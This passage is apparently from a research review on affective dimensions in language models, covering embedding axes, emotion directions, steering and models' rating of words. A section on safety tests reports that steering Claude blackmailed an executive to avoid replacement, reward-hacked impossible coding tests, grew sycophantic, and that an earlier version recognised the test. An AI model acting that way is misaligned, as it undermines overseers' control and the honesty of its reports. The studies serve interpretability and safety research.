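The first component is evaluation in both tables. Good–bad is its strongest scale in all three Gemma models, and in the survey the component runs from *fraud* and *thief* to *graceful* and *peace*. The third component corresponds roughly to activity. It separates *chair* and *box* from *tornado* and *puppies* in the survey, and *calm* and *slow* from *rapid* and *danger* in Gemma.

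The second component differs between the survey and Gemma. In the survey it runs from *lazy* and *soft* to *sword* and *army*, which looks like potency. In Gemma it runs from *plain*, *slow* and *base* to *spicy*, *fiery* and *charming*, and its strongest scales are blank–colourful and bland–savoury. Kozlowski and colleagues call this "vibrancy" and concede that it is not really potency, but they still describe the overall structure as closely resembling the human one. This somewhat overstates the resemblance, because the embedding matrices reproduce evaluation clearly and activity approximately but do not have potency, the third of Osgood's dimensions, as a main component.

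Potency and activity seem to have partly merged in the human benchmark itself, as Osgood's group found for social objects. The scales with the most weight in the survey's second component are passive–active and slow–fast, and only the words at its extremes suggest strength.

The human and model components might also differ only by a rotation. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) checked for this in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, a follow-up study of hidden activations in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Again the first component matched evaluation, and the second and third matched their human counterparts less well. But the three-dimensional spaces lined up closely when the analysis could rotate them. This test is more lenient because it searches for the best-matching directions and had only 32 scales to fit. The result suggests that the activations contain information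 about potency but don't neatly separate it from other information.

A researcher can still build a strong–weak axis in an embedding matrix and score words on it. The scores need their own check against human potency ratings, because accurate scores for evaluation do not show that the potency scores are accurate.

### Overlapping axes and whitening

In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, many pairs of axes are almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05, but many others have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The latter are larger than the cosine between two random directions, which is typically only about 0.03 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Token vectors are less evenly spread than random ones, and Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, found large differences among dozens of open models. In most of the larger ones, unrelated tokens rarely had cosines above about 0.09, while in a second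 group, mostly smaller models, the average cosine between tokens was often well above zero. This general similarity affects the axes less than it affects the words, because subtracting one vector from another largely cancels it.

One explanation for overlapping axes is that a model has to represent far more features than its few thousand dimensions. It cannot make them all perpendicular, so some unrelated features interfere slightly with each other. Kozlowski and colleagues argue instead that the overlaps between their axes are meaningful, because people associate kindness with softness in speech and thought.

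They tested this with whitening, a way of rescaling a space so that its directions are uncorrelated and the vectors spread equally along all of them. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction and how their coordinates vary together, the whitened version of a vector $\mathbf w$ is

$$\tilde{\mathbf w}=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf w.$$

Suppose each vector has two uncorrelated numbers, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. Whitening halves the first number and leaves the second unchanged. If the axis from *cruel* to *kind* is (2, 1) and the axis from *hard* to *soft* is (2, −1), their cosine is 0.6. After whitening, the axes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0. The cosine falls because whitening shrinks the first component, which the two axes share and which might represent general pleasantness.

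Whitening the real matrices lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. If the overlaps had been pure noise, removing them should have left the correlations unchanged or improved them. People's ratings of kindness depend partly on general pleasantness, and whitening reduces its effect on the score. Part of the drop may instead come from amplified noise, because whitening also stretches the directions along which words differ least, and those may hold mostly noise. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that the effect of whitening on sentence embeddings depends on the model and the task, and that whitening makes classification worse.

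Kozlowski and colleagues took the whitening step from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which had a different purpose. Park and colleagues wanted to change one concept in a model's output without changing others. Switching from English to French, for example, should not turn a king into a queen. They therefore looked for a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. By that standard, kindness and softness should also be perpendicular, because a thing can be kind and hard. But the semantic differential measures which qualities people associate, so it is meant to detect overlap even between qualities that can occur separately.

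Park and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to inferring meaning from the angles between vectors. A model's next-word probabilities depend on products between a vector for the context and an output vector for each token. Stretching one set of vectors and shrinking the other to compensate would change the angles but leave every probability the same. So nothing in the training objective makes the ordinary cosine the right measure of similarity. The correlation of 0.76 with the survey partly answers this objection, since it shows that ordinary cosines carry information about human associations.

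In *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues applied whitening to words for emotions and found that joy came out roughly perpendicular to sadness instead of opposite to it. They got the same result with nonsense categories and with a matrix of random, untrained vectors. Perpendicular axes in a whitened space are therefore poor evidence that a model represents two meanings separately.

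Even when the overlap between evaluation and potency is meaningful, a group's potency score can partly reflect evaluation. Controlling for evaluation, as with word embeddings, removes the effect of that overlap without distorting the rest of the space.

### Shifting "winter" toward "beautiful"

Kozlowski and colleagues moved word vectors to test whether a word's position affects a model's answers about it. In their example, they moved the vector for *winter* along the ugly–beautiful axis, then measured whether the model associated winter more with *kind* or with *cruel*.

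The model first answers with the matrix unchanged. The prompt names the two adjectives and supplies the beginning of the answer, so that the next word should be one of them. The researchers read off the probabilities of both and compute the share that goes to the positive one,

$$\frac{p(\text{kind})}{p(\text{kind})+p(\text{cruel})}.$$

They average this over the scale's ten pairs of opposites and both orders of presenting each pair, since a model may be biased towards whichever word comes first. Then they move the word's vector along the axis by 0.35 times the vector's length, rescale the result to the original length and ask again. They do this for every word, in both directions along every axis.

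The arithmetic shows what to expect. Let $\mathbf w$ be the word's vector, $\mathbf a$ the axis of the shift and $\mathbf b$ the axis of the question, all of length 1. Before rescaling, the word's projection on $\mathbf b$ changes from $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf b$ to

$$(\mathbf w+0.35\,\mathbf a)\cdot\mathbf b=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf b+0.35\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b).$$

Making *winter* more beautiful also moves it about 0.1 toward *kind* if the two axes have a cosine of 0.3, but not at all if they are perpendicular.

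The models' answers followed this pattern. In all three Gemma models, the side effect on the second scale grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes. In the smallest model, side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of axes. The effects were smaller in the two larger models but still substantial.

Shifting *winter* along the beautiful–ugly axis necessarily moves it toward *kind* as well, because that axis overlaps with kind–cruel. The new finding is that this movement still affects the answer after the vector passes through all the model's layers. This is causal evidence that positions in the matrix matter, which a correlation with human ratings cannot provide, but it does not prove that the kind–cruel axis accounts for the whole effect. A more precise test would subtract the overlapping part from the beautiful–ugly axis, shift the word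 along what remains and see whether the side effect disappears.

Some independent evidence suggests that the cosine matters but does not fully explain how well a direction steers a model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares 14 directions for steering truthfulness or sentiment in three models. It predicts each direction's effect from its cosine with a reference direction and from how strongly the model could be steered before side effects grew too large. These predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or more in all six cases. For sentiment, though, some directions worked better than predicted in two of the models (in one case, 1.51 times as well as the reference instead of the predicted 1.19), so the part of these directions that did not overlap with the reference must also have had an effect.

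These side effects are a problem for anyone trying to correct a bias, because shifting a group's name away from *weak* may also change the model's ratings of how good, big or dangerous the group is. The cosines give a rough idea of which other associations will change, and in which direction.

### What the matrix leaves out

The restriction to single tokens excluded 59 of the study's 360 words, about one in six, although these were ordinary English words. It would exclude many more surnames, and every group whose name is a phrase, such as "undocumented immigrants". The vectors also ignore context, so they mix a word's senses as word2vec does. Kozlowski and Boutyline avoided both limits by averaging hidden activations over whole prompts about each word. With all 360 words and 32 scales, correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8. Side effects of steering again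 tracked the cosine between axes. They were much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in a 3-billion one, but so were the effects on the scale being steered. The follow-up uses the same survey, and both its authors worked on the first study, so it extends the finding but is not an independent replication.

The embedding matrix's role varies between models. In some, a single matrix both supplies the starting vectors and scores the candidates for the next token at the output. *Kronecker Embeddings* lists Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 among them, while larger Llama 3 models keep two separate matrices. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. After they aligned the spaces with the best-fitting linear transformation, the shared matrix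 had an average cosine of 0.72 with the other version's output matrix but only 0.53 with its input matrix. The shared matrix is closer to the output matrix because its use at the output changes it more early in training.

An affective score from Gemma's matrix may therefore reflect when the model would output a word more than how it processes the word as input. This could partly explain why Gemma's scores agree with people's better than Llama's and Qwen's do, but the model families differ in many other ways, and some of the smaller Llama models also use one matrix for both input and output.

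The intervention measures only the model's choice between two adjectives, which amounts to an answer on a questionnaire. Research on personality suggests caution about treating such answers as behaviour. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that steering a Llama model along directions for the "Big Five" personality traits shifted its questionnaire answers, but that other material in the prompt could easily override the effect. According to *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), models trained to show a trait did well on a multiple-choice inventory but worse when responding to realistic situations or when a classifier judged their writing style. The *winter* experiment therefore does not show that moving a group's name toward *kind* would change how a model treats a member of that group.

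### Questionnaire items and personality traits

Other researchers have compared vectors with the structure of psychological questionnaires rather than with single adjective scales. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, to embed the 57 items of a questionnaire that measures 19 values with three items each. Each item describes a person to whom something is important, such as having a good time or living in a secure country. In human data, opposed values such as conformity and self-direction correlate negatively.

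The raw vectors showed almost no negative correlations, because the items' similar wording makes even opposed items look alike. Pellert and colleagues subtracted the average of all 57 vectors from each one to remove what the items share, much as subtracting *bad* from *good* removes what those two words share. With the best of five embedding models, the resulting correlations between values had a correlation of 0.74 with those from 49 countries, accounting for 55% of the variance.

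Centring makes some negative correlations inevitable, because vectors that add up to zero cannot all point the same way. Even random vectors would have slightly negative correlations on average after centring. The 0.74 is more informative, because it shows that the negative correlations tend to fall between values that people treat as opposed. However, the questionnaire is freely available online, so the model may have seen it, or the theory behind it, during training.

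Personality traits give a different set of main dimensions. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, derived directions for 385 trait scales from the hidden activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. For each scale, they had the model respond to situations as a fictional character with a given trait, then as one with the opposite trait, and subtracted the average activations. Similarities among the directions correlated at 0.77 with those among the traits in millions of human ratings of fictional characters, and at 0.71 when they left out comparisons between near-synonyms.

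The two largest components were intellectual competence (37% of the variance) and social warmth (22%). These are roughly the diagonals of the plane formed by evaluation and potency. As with human raters, the dimensions that emerge seem to depend on whether the concepts are kinds of person or words in general, although the two studies also used different models and kinds of vector.

The competence component may partly reflect writing style. Its strongest scales include small vocabulary–big vocabulary and vague–precise, and the activations come from text that the model wrote in character. Geng and colleagues also scored 256 other characters from their quoted lines. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.33, and the method failed for characters whose speech differs from their personality. For example, Aladdin scored as studious and disciplined because of his clever talk, but people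 see him as a spontaneous idler.

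## Affective directions in hidden activations

Hidden activations depend on context, so they can carry information about emotion even when a text contains no emotion word. Researchers derive directions from activations much as they do from word vectors, but they usually average over many texts instead of subtracting one word's vector from another's.

The most detailed study comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotion words, such as *afraid* and *worthless*, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. They also steered the model by adding one of these directions to its activations, to see how its choices and actions changed.

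### From stories to a direction

For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a student who loses a scholarship or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the character does, says and thinks.

The researchers then ran the 1,200 stories for each emotion through the model and recorded the activations at every layer. They averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, since the first lines of a story may not yet reveal the emotion, and then over the stories. If $\bar{\mathbf h}_e$ is the result for emotion $e$, the next step subtracts the mean over all the emotions:

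$$\mathbf d_e=\bar{\mathbf h}_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar{\mathbf h}_{e'}$$

This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction. Differences unrelated to emotion can remain, for instance if angry characters talk more than sad ones. To reduce these, the researchers recorded activations on dialogues without emotional content and found the principal components $\mathbf u_1,\dots,\mathbf u_m$ that explain half the variance there. They removed these components from each direction:

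$$\mathbf v_e=\mathbf d_e-\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\mathbf d_e\cdot\mathbf u_j)\,\mathbf u_j$$

The result, $\mathbf v_e$, is the emotion vector. Projecting a token's activation onto it gives the reading for that emotion at that token.

Suppose there are only two emotions and each activation has three numbers. Happy stories average (4, 6, 2) and sad ones (0, 6, 1), so the overall mean is (2, 6, 1.5). Subtracting it from the happy average leaves (2, 0, 0.5). The second number cancels because it is the same for both emotions. If neutral dialogues vary only in the third number, the last step sets that number to zero, leaving (2, 0, 0). Readings along this direction depend only on an activation's first number, so a new token with the activation (3, 5, 9) has a reading of 3 once the direction is rescaled to length 1.

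This method doesn't need an opposite for each emotion, which helps with emotions like *nostalgic* that have no obvious one. But because it subtracts the average of all the emotion vectors, each direction depends on which other emotions are on the list. When the researchers sorted the 171 vectors into ten clusters, 98 fell into the clusters for anger, fear and despair, so the average is probably unpleasant. The vector for a mildly unpleasant emotion such as *bored* may therefore point slightly toward the pleasant side.

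### What a reading detects

The vectors gave high readings on passages that suited their emotions in documents unrelated to the stories. A stricter test kept the wording almost the same. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol, and asks for more. The larger dose is life-threatening. Early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the reading for *terrified* was higher for the larger dose.

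Most of the evidence that activations encode emotions shows only that a simple classifier can tell emotional texts apart. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well static word vectors can do this. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that an independent replication had generated with a Qwen model from the same instructions. He represented each story by the average of its word vectors, ignoring word order, and built the emotion directions in the same way as Sofroniew and colleagues. On held-out topics, this method picked the right emotion for 41 to 51% of the stories, depending on which word vectors he used, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Directions built only from the vectors for the emotion words still reached 28 to 33%.

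A story written without the word *grief* can still contain *funeral* or *widow*, so telling the stories apart requires little more than word associations. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves expected simple embeddings to show a similar arrangement of emotions. Barenholtz notes that his method cannot address the steering results or the prompts in which only a quantity changes, and he considers these the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

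A reading that reflects word associations is still useful for measuring affective meaning, since the semantic differential measures associations. But a researcher who finds that a group's name has an unpleasant reading in a model's activations should check whether GloVe gives the same result, because if it does, the activations have added little to what GloVe already shows.

### Valence, arousal and the missing third dimension

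In a principal component analysis of the 171 vectors, the first component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated at 0.81 with pleasure ratings and the second at 0.66 with arousal ratings. In some layers, arousal was spread over the second and third components.

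The human ratings come from a set of norms for pleasure, arousal and dominance, but Sofroniew and colleagues report correlations only for the first two, so it is unknown whether a later component matches dominance. Their clusters give some reason to think one might. One cluster puts *proud*, *triumphant* and *valiant* together with *spiteful*, *vengeful* and *greedy*. These words differ in pleasantness, but most of them describe someone who prevails over others or wants to. Anger and fear, both unpleasant and intense but different in how much control a person feels, also fall into separate clusters. Clusters can form for many reasons, though. Correlating the remaining components with the dominance ratings of the same 45 words would be an easy and direct test.

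Two-dimensional structure of this kind also appears in models with public weights. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B using Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They asked each model to name the emotion in a comment and kept the activations for the comments it got right. They then trained a classifier for each pair of emotions at every layer and used its accuracy as the distance between the two, so emotions that were easier to tell apart were farther apart. They used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the emotions, which they rotated and rescaled to fit human ratings of valence and arousal as closely as possible. To estimate how good a fit chance would produce, they shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times.

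The fit was significantly better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including the last 14. In a repeat with the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the same was true of 34 of 80 layers, mostly late ones. According to Choi and Weber, a separate study by Sun and colleagues also found a valence–arousal plane in a Llama 3.1 model and two Qwen3 models, so the pattern does not depend on one company's training.

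A significant fit can still be loose, and valence and arousal make up only part of the geometry. In Gemma, the distances among 20 emotions were spread over the equivalent of about 17 dimensions. A two-dimensional map also cannot show a third affective dimension, such as dominance, although the word list that supplied the human ratings includes dominance scores. The comments were probably easy ones, because Gemma named the right emotion for only about 19% of them and Mistral for about 14%.

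The two studies neither show nor rule out that potency or dominance is a main dimension of the activations. Kozlowski and Boutyline's results suggest that activations mix potency with other information, so a researcher who needs potency scores would have to build a potency direction, perhaps from stories about powerful and powerless characters.

### Whose emotion a reading reflects

The layer partly determines what a reading reflects. In early layers, the reading at an emotion word is similar whether a user says they feel that emotion or says they do not. Readings from later layers reflect the negation and follow whichever emotion is relevant to the words that come next.

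This makes readings just before a reply especially informative. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one that would suit the answer, such as a cheerful remark about a reckless investment. Readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, correlated with readings on the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

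The researchers also looked for directions specific to Claude, using dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's. Both sets stayed much the same when the human and the AI swapped roles and when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2", so a high reading for *angry* does not show that the anger is Claude's.

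The researchers also did not find a lasting emotional state attached to a character. They trained a classifier on generated dialogues in which a character hides an emotion or talks about something else. On held-out dialogues, it identified the correct emotion out of 15 with 39 to 83% accuracy, depending on the type of dialogue. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. A probe for attitudes toward a social group could fail in the same way if researchers train and test it only on text that a model generated for that purpose.

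The researchers did find directions for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker does not express. The reading for unexpressed anger rises when a user insults Claude and Claude replies calmly, while the ordinary *angry* reading does not. They conclude that these directions represent the deflection of an emotion. Steering along them had little or no effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail, whereas some of the ordinary emotion vectors had large effects, which suggests that the unexpressed-anger reading is not a sign of hidden anger.

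Training a language model to be an assistant also changes the readings. At the colon before its reply, the assistant had higher readings than the original model for *brooding*, *gloomy* and *reflective*, and lower ones for *playful*, *enthusiastic* and *spiteful*. The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts. Since the readings predict the tone of a reply, the shift probably reflects a more subdued way of answering and is weak evidence of how the model evaluates any particular subject.

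### Preferences among 64 activities

The preference experiment comes closest to measuring attitudes, because each reading belongs to a particular target. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, eight in each of eight categories, ranging from helpful and social to unsafe. They asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs (64 × 63). They measured its preference by comparing how strongly the model favoured "A" or "B" as the next token, rather than by having it generate an answer.

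They turned the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a player gains more points for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with score $R_A$ should win against one with score $R_B$ with probability

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

The scores ran from 2885 for openly admitting uncertainty to 521 for providing instructions for a mass-casualty attack. Formatting data into tables scored 1374.

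In a separate prompt, the researchers asked how Claude would feel about each activity and took readings from the middle layers on the tokens describing that activity. Across the 64 activities, the correlation with Elo score was 0.71 for the *blissful* reading and −0.74 for the *hostile* reading.

Much of this correlation comes from the contrast between harmful activities and the rest. Without the 16 activities that the study classes as unsafe or misaligned, the correlations between the published scores and readings are about 0.49 and −0.50. Readings for single activities can be far off. Working on something "genuinely boring" has a *blissful* reading of 0.023, the same as a day of writing Python code, while the top-rated activity has a reading of only 0.004.

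To test for causation, the researchers divided the activities into two halves and steered the model on the tokens of one half. They did this by adding an emotion vector at a strength of 0.5, or half the typical length of the activations at that layer. The *blissful* vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the *hostile* vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being preferred from 50% to 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's readings had tracked preference before steering.

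The effect seems to depend mostly on valence. The more pleasant Claude rated an emotion, the more positively that emotion's readings correlated with preference (the correlation between these two measures was 0.76). Arousal had a weaker, negative relationship with preference. In semantic differential terms, the experiment therefore mostly measures evaluation.

Steering at a strength of 0.5 may also disrupt the model's representation of the activity itself. When the researchers steered toward *blissful* and asked for a description of defrauding elderly people, the model described fraud as "a delightful and heartwarming activity" at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, it wrote about spreading happiness and didn't mention fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from this disruption rather than from a more positive evaluation of the same activity.

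The correlation between readings and preference was about the same throughout the model, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A reading can therefore predict a choice at a layer where steering would hardly affect that choice.

Preferences can also change substantially while the readings barely change. Before assistant training, being free from human oversight scored 1619, above proofreading. Afterwards it scored 620, near the bottom, but its *hostile* reading on the activity's tokens only went from 0.012 to 0.011. The researchers computed the two sets of scores slightly differently, but that can hardly explain such a large drop in rank.

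### Effects of steering on blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy

The same vectors affected what the model did in safety tests. In the blackmail test, Claude plays an AI system at a company and learns from emails that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs in one form of the scenario.

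Reward hacking means passing a test without doing the task it is meant to check. Here the model had to write code for seven tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It could either report this or use a trick to pass the tests. The table gives the rates of blackmail at a steering strength of 0.05 and of reward hacking at a strength of 0.1.

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
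| Toward *desperate* | 72% | about 70% |
| Away from *desperate* | 0% | about 5% |
| Toward *calm* | 0% | about 10% |
| Away from *calm* | 66% | about 65% |

Valence alone does not explain the blackmail results, because steering toward *happy* and steering toward *sad* both lowered the blackmail rate. Steering away from *nervous* raised it. Steering toward *angry* raised it at low strength, but at high strength the model tended to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage and did not count as blackmail.

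Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them instead of being accurate. Steering toward *happy*, *loving* or *calm* increased it, and steering away from them reduced it but made replies harsher. When asked about paintings that supposedly predict the future, the unsteered model suggested coincidence, while the model steered toward *loving* called the user's ability a gift.

An affective direction's influence does not always show in the model's text. In one coding task, steering toward *desperate* raised the rate of reward hacking from 30% to 100%, but the published transcript has no visible signs of emotion, so someone who scored only the model's writing would have found nothing unusual.

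Strong steering can, however, make a model's output incoherent. Choi and Weber steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct toward joy or anger while it wrote single sentences, and three people rated the results from 1 to 10. Sentences steered toward joy averaged 7.3 for pleasantness and 8.5 for coherence. Those steered toward anger averaged 1.1 and 2.4, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. The direction clearly affects tone, but raters can hardly judge the attitude in a sentence they cannot follow. Steering toward one emotion can also affect related emotions, much as in embedding matrices. In Claude, steering toward *desperate* also made words such as *angry* and *guilty* more likely.

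### Representing an emotion and holding an attitude

These studies show that models represent emotions and that the representations affect behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise states that the strongest current evidence concerns emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions". Representing an emotion is different from having an attitude toward a target, meaning an evaluative association with it. A model needs to represent fear to continue a story about refugees crossing the sea, but that does not mean it associates refugees with anything bad.

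The *afraid* reading on the word *refugees* could be high because the refugees are afraid, because someone in the story fears them, or because the scene is dangerous. Only the second involves an attitude toward refugees, and that attitude may be the character's rather than the model's. The activity experiment has the same ambiguity. Helping someone stalk an ex-partner has the highest *hostile* reading of the 64 activities, but that reading may reflect the stalker's hostility.

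A reading on a target's tokens counts as evidence of an implicit attitude if it persists when the surrounding text changes. To check this, a researcher can put the names of several groups into the same large set of sentences that don't say what the group feels or how others feel about it, then compare the average readings at the names. The difference between groups should persist across sentences and at later words that refer back to the group.

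Even a stable difference may have no effect on what the model does with the target. The evidence is stronger if the readings predict how the model evaluates or chooses between targets, and if steering on the target's tokens alone changes those choices. The activity experiment meets both conditions, at least for choices between descriptions. But its targets are whole activities in a single prompt, so it does not show that a group's name would give the same reading in different texts.

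### Word associations and hidden geometry

Researchers who can't see a model's activations have to infer such associations from its answers. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, measured how closely answers about words match activations in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 5,000 common English nouns and two tasks from psychology. In the forced-choice task, the model picked the two words most related to a given noun from a list of 16, until every noun had appeared with every other. In the free-association task, it gave the first five words it associated with each noun, over 126 runs.

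Two nouns count as similar in behaviour if they draw similar responses, and similar in the activations if their vectors have a high cosine similarity. The researchers compared the two across 500,000 pairs of nouns. Averaged over models, layers and prompts, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association, about the same as the 0.20 for fastText, a static word embedding. The advantage of forced choice was largest for abstract nouns, including words for feelings.

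This is partly because free answers draw on a huge vocabulary, so two nouns rarely share many responses, whereas fixed options force the model to compare every noun with every other. A rating scale also limits the possible answers, so it might reflect a model's internal associations better than free text does. But the study covers general similarity of meaning, not affect, and it did not test whether altering activations would change the answers.

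A model's activations correlated much more strongly with those of the other seven models (0.74) than with its own answers. Most of this geometry is therefore common to all eight models, which limits how well it can explain why one model chooses differently from another. Adding forced-choice answers to the other models and two word embeddings as predictors raised the explained variance in a model's activations by about 2 percentage points.

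## Asking models to rate concepts

Researchers can give a language model the same questionnaire that Osgood's raters filled in. They don't need access to the model's vectors, so the method works with commercial models available only through an API. It also works for phrases, which have no single vector in an embedding matrix. But a rating is an explicit answer, so it depends on the wording of the question and on how the developer trained the model to respond.

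### From a prompt to a rating

A typical prompt describes the scale, names the target and asks for only a number. In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to rate how reading an expression "makes a person feel", from 1 for very negative to 9 for very positive. The prompt included three examples for each end of the scale, including *wreck* and *vacation*. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) say in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* that a model given no examples may keep its ratings within too narrow a range, such as 2 to 4. They also recommend starting a new conversation for every word, because earlier answers can influence later ones.

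When a model answers, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. The simplest rating is the most probable number. Researchers can also let the software pick at random according to the probabilities, repeat this several times and average the results. If they can see the probabilities themselves, they can compute the average that endless repetition would give, which is the expected rating:

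$$\hat r=\frac{\sum_k k\,p(k)}{\sum_k p(k)}$$

Here $p(k)$ is the probability of the answer $k$, and the denominator corrects for any probability that goes to tokens outside the scale. When Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4o how concrete *shoot a film* is on a scale from 1 to 5, the probabilities were 0.646 for 4, 0.346 for 3, 0.006 for 5 and 0.001 for 2. The products add up to 3.654 and the probabilities to 0.999, so the expected rating is 3.66. Reporting only the most probable answer, 4, would leave out the large probability of a 3. Averaging repeated samples approximates the expected rating. The standard deviation of the answers is 0.49, so an average of five answers would typically be off by about 0.22 and an average of twenty by 0.11.

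Averaging over a model's possible answers, rather than taking the most probable one, modestly improves accuracy. Across 62,889 expressions, GPT-4o's expected ratings correlated with human concreteness ratings at 0.812, compared with 0.798 for its most probable answers. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) found that averaging five sampled answers raised the correlation with human ratings by an average of 0.032 over using the single most probable answer. The improvement held for all ten of their models and all 14 kinds of rating.

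The wording also determines whose reaction the rating describes. If a prompt asks how a word makes "a person" feel, the model has to predict other people's reactions. Kriegmair and Wulff's arousal prompt, copied from a human study, instead asks "how you felt while reading each word". A model can predict that many people dislike a group without rating the group badly itself. A study of attitudes should therefore ask separately for the model's own rating and the rating most people would give. If the two ratings always match, the model may be predicting most people's rating both times.

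### Agreement with human norms

Martínez and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of single words with three lists of human ratings: the list of nearly 14,000 words that Alhothali and Hoey used, the smaller Glasgow norms, and Mohammad's lexicon. The table gives GPT-4o's correlation with each list, next to that list's correlations with the other two.

| Human list | Valence: GPT-4o | Valence: other lists | Arousal: GPT-4o | Arousal: other lists |
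|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000-word list | 0.90 | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.61, 0.68 |
| Glasgow norms | 0.93 | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.54, 0.61 |
| Mohammad's lexicon | 0.87 | 0.86, 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54, 0.68 |

GPT-4o's ratings agree with each list of human norms about as well as the lists agree with one another, and often better for arousal. Its lower agreement scores for arousal therefore reflect differences among the human norms at least as much as shortcomings of the model.

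In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to pictures and to separate emotions. They gave five models the original rating tasks twenty times each and treated every run as a participant. For a standard set of English words, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence, 0.79 for arousal, and between 0.89 and 0.93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. For one set of pictures, the correlations were 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. Ogg and colleagues conclude that models match people better on the five emotions than on valence and arousal, but GPT-4o's word ratings show this gap only for arousal.

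They also found that a model's twenty runs differed from one another less than people did, for every model and dataset. The runs all sample from the same probabilities, so their variation measures how consistent the model is and cannot be used to estimate how much people disagree about a concept.

Dominance gets less attention than valence and arousal. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, asked eight models the Glasgow questions, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The models generally agreed with people less on dominance than on valence or arousal. Word embeddings show a similar weakness on potency and related dimensions, such as dominance.

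### Extreme ratings and entangled dimensions

The most direct test of EPA ratings is *Affective connotations according to LLMs* (Combs, Dametto and colleagues, 2025). It tests GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large on words for identities, behaviours, modifiers and settings in American English, French and German. The models' ratings correlated strongly with those of people from the same language culture. The models tended to do better in English, though this varied with the dimension and the type of word. But their ratings were too extreme, and the correlations between evaluation, potency and activity only loosely resembled those in human ratings.

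Some of the extremity may come from comparing one answer from a model with the average of many people's answers. Suppose six out of ten people rate a concept +3 and the other four rate it 0. Their average is +1.8, but a model that predicts the most common answer will give +3. Martínez and colleagues suggest this explanation for GPT-4o, whose ratings were also more extreme than people's and bunched around whole numbers. Expected ratings solve the problem only if a model spreads its probabilities as widely as people spread their answers, and results from Ogg and colleagues suggest that models spread theirs less widely.

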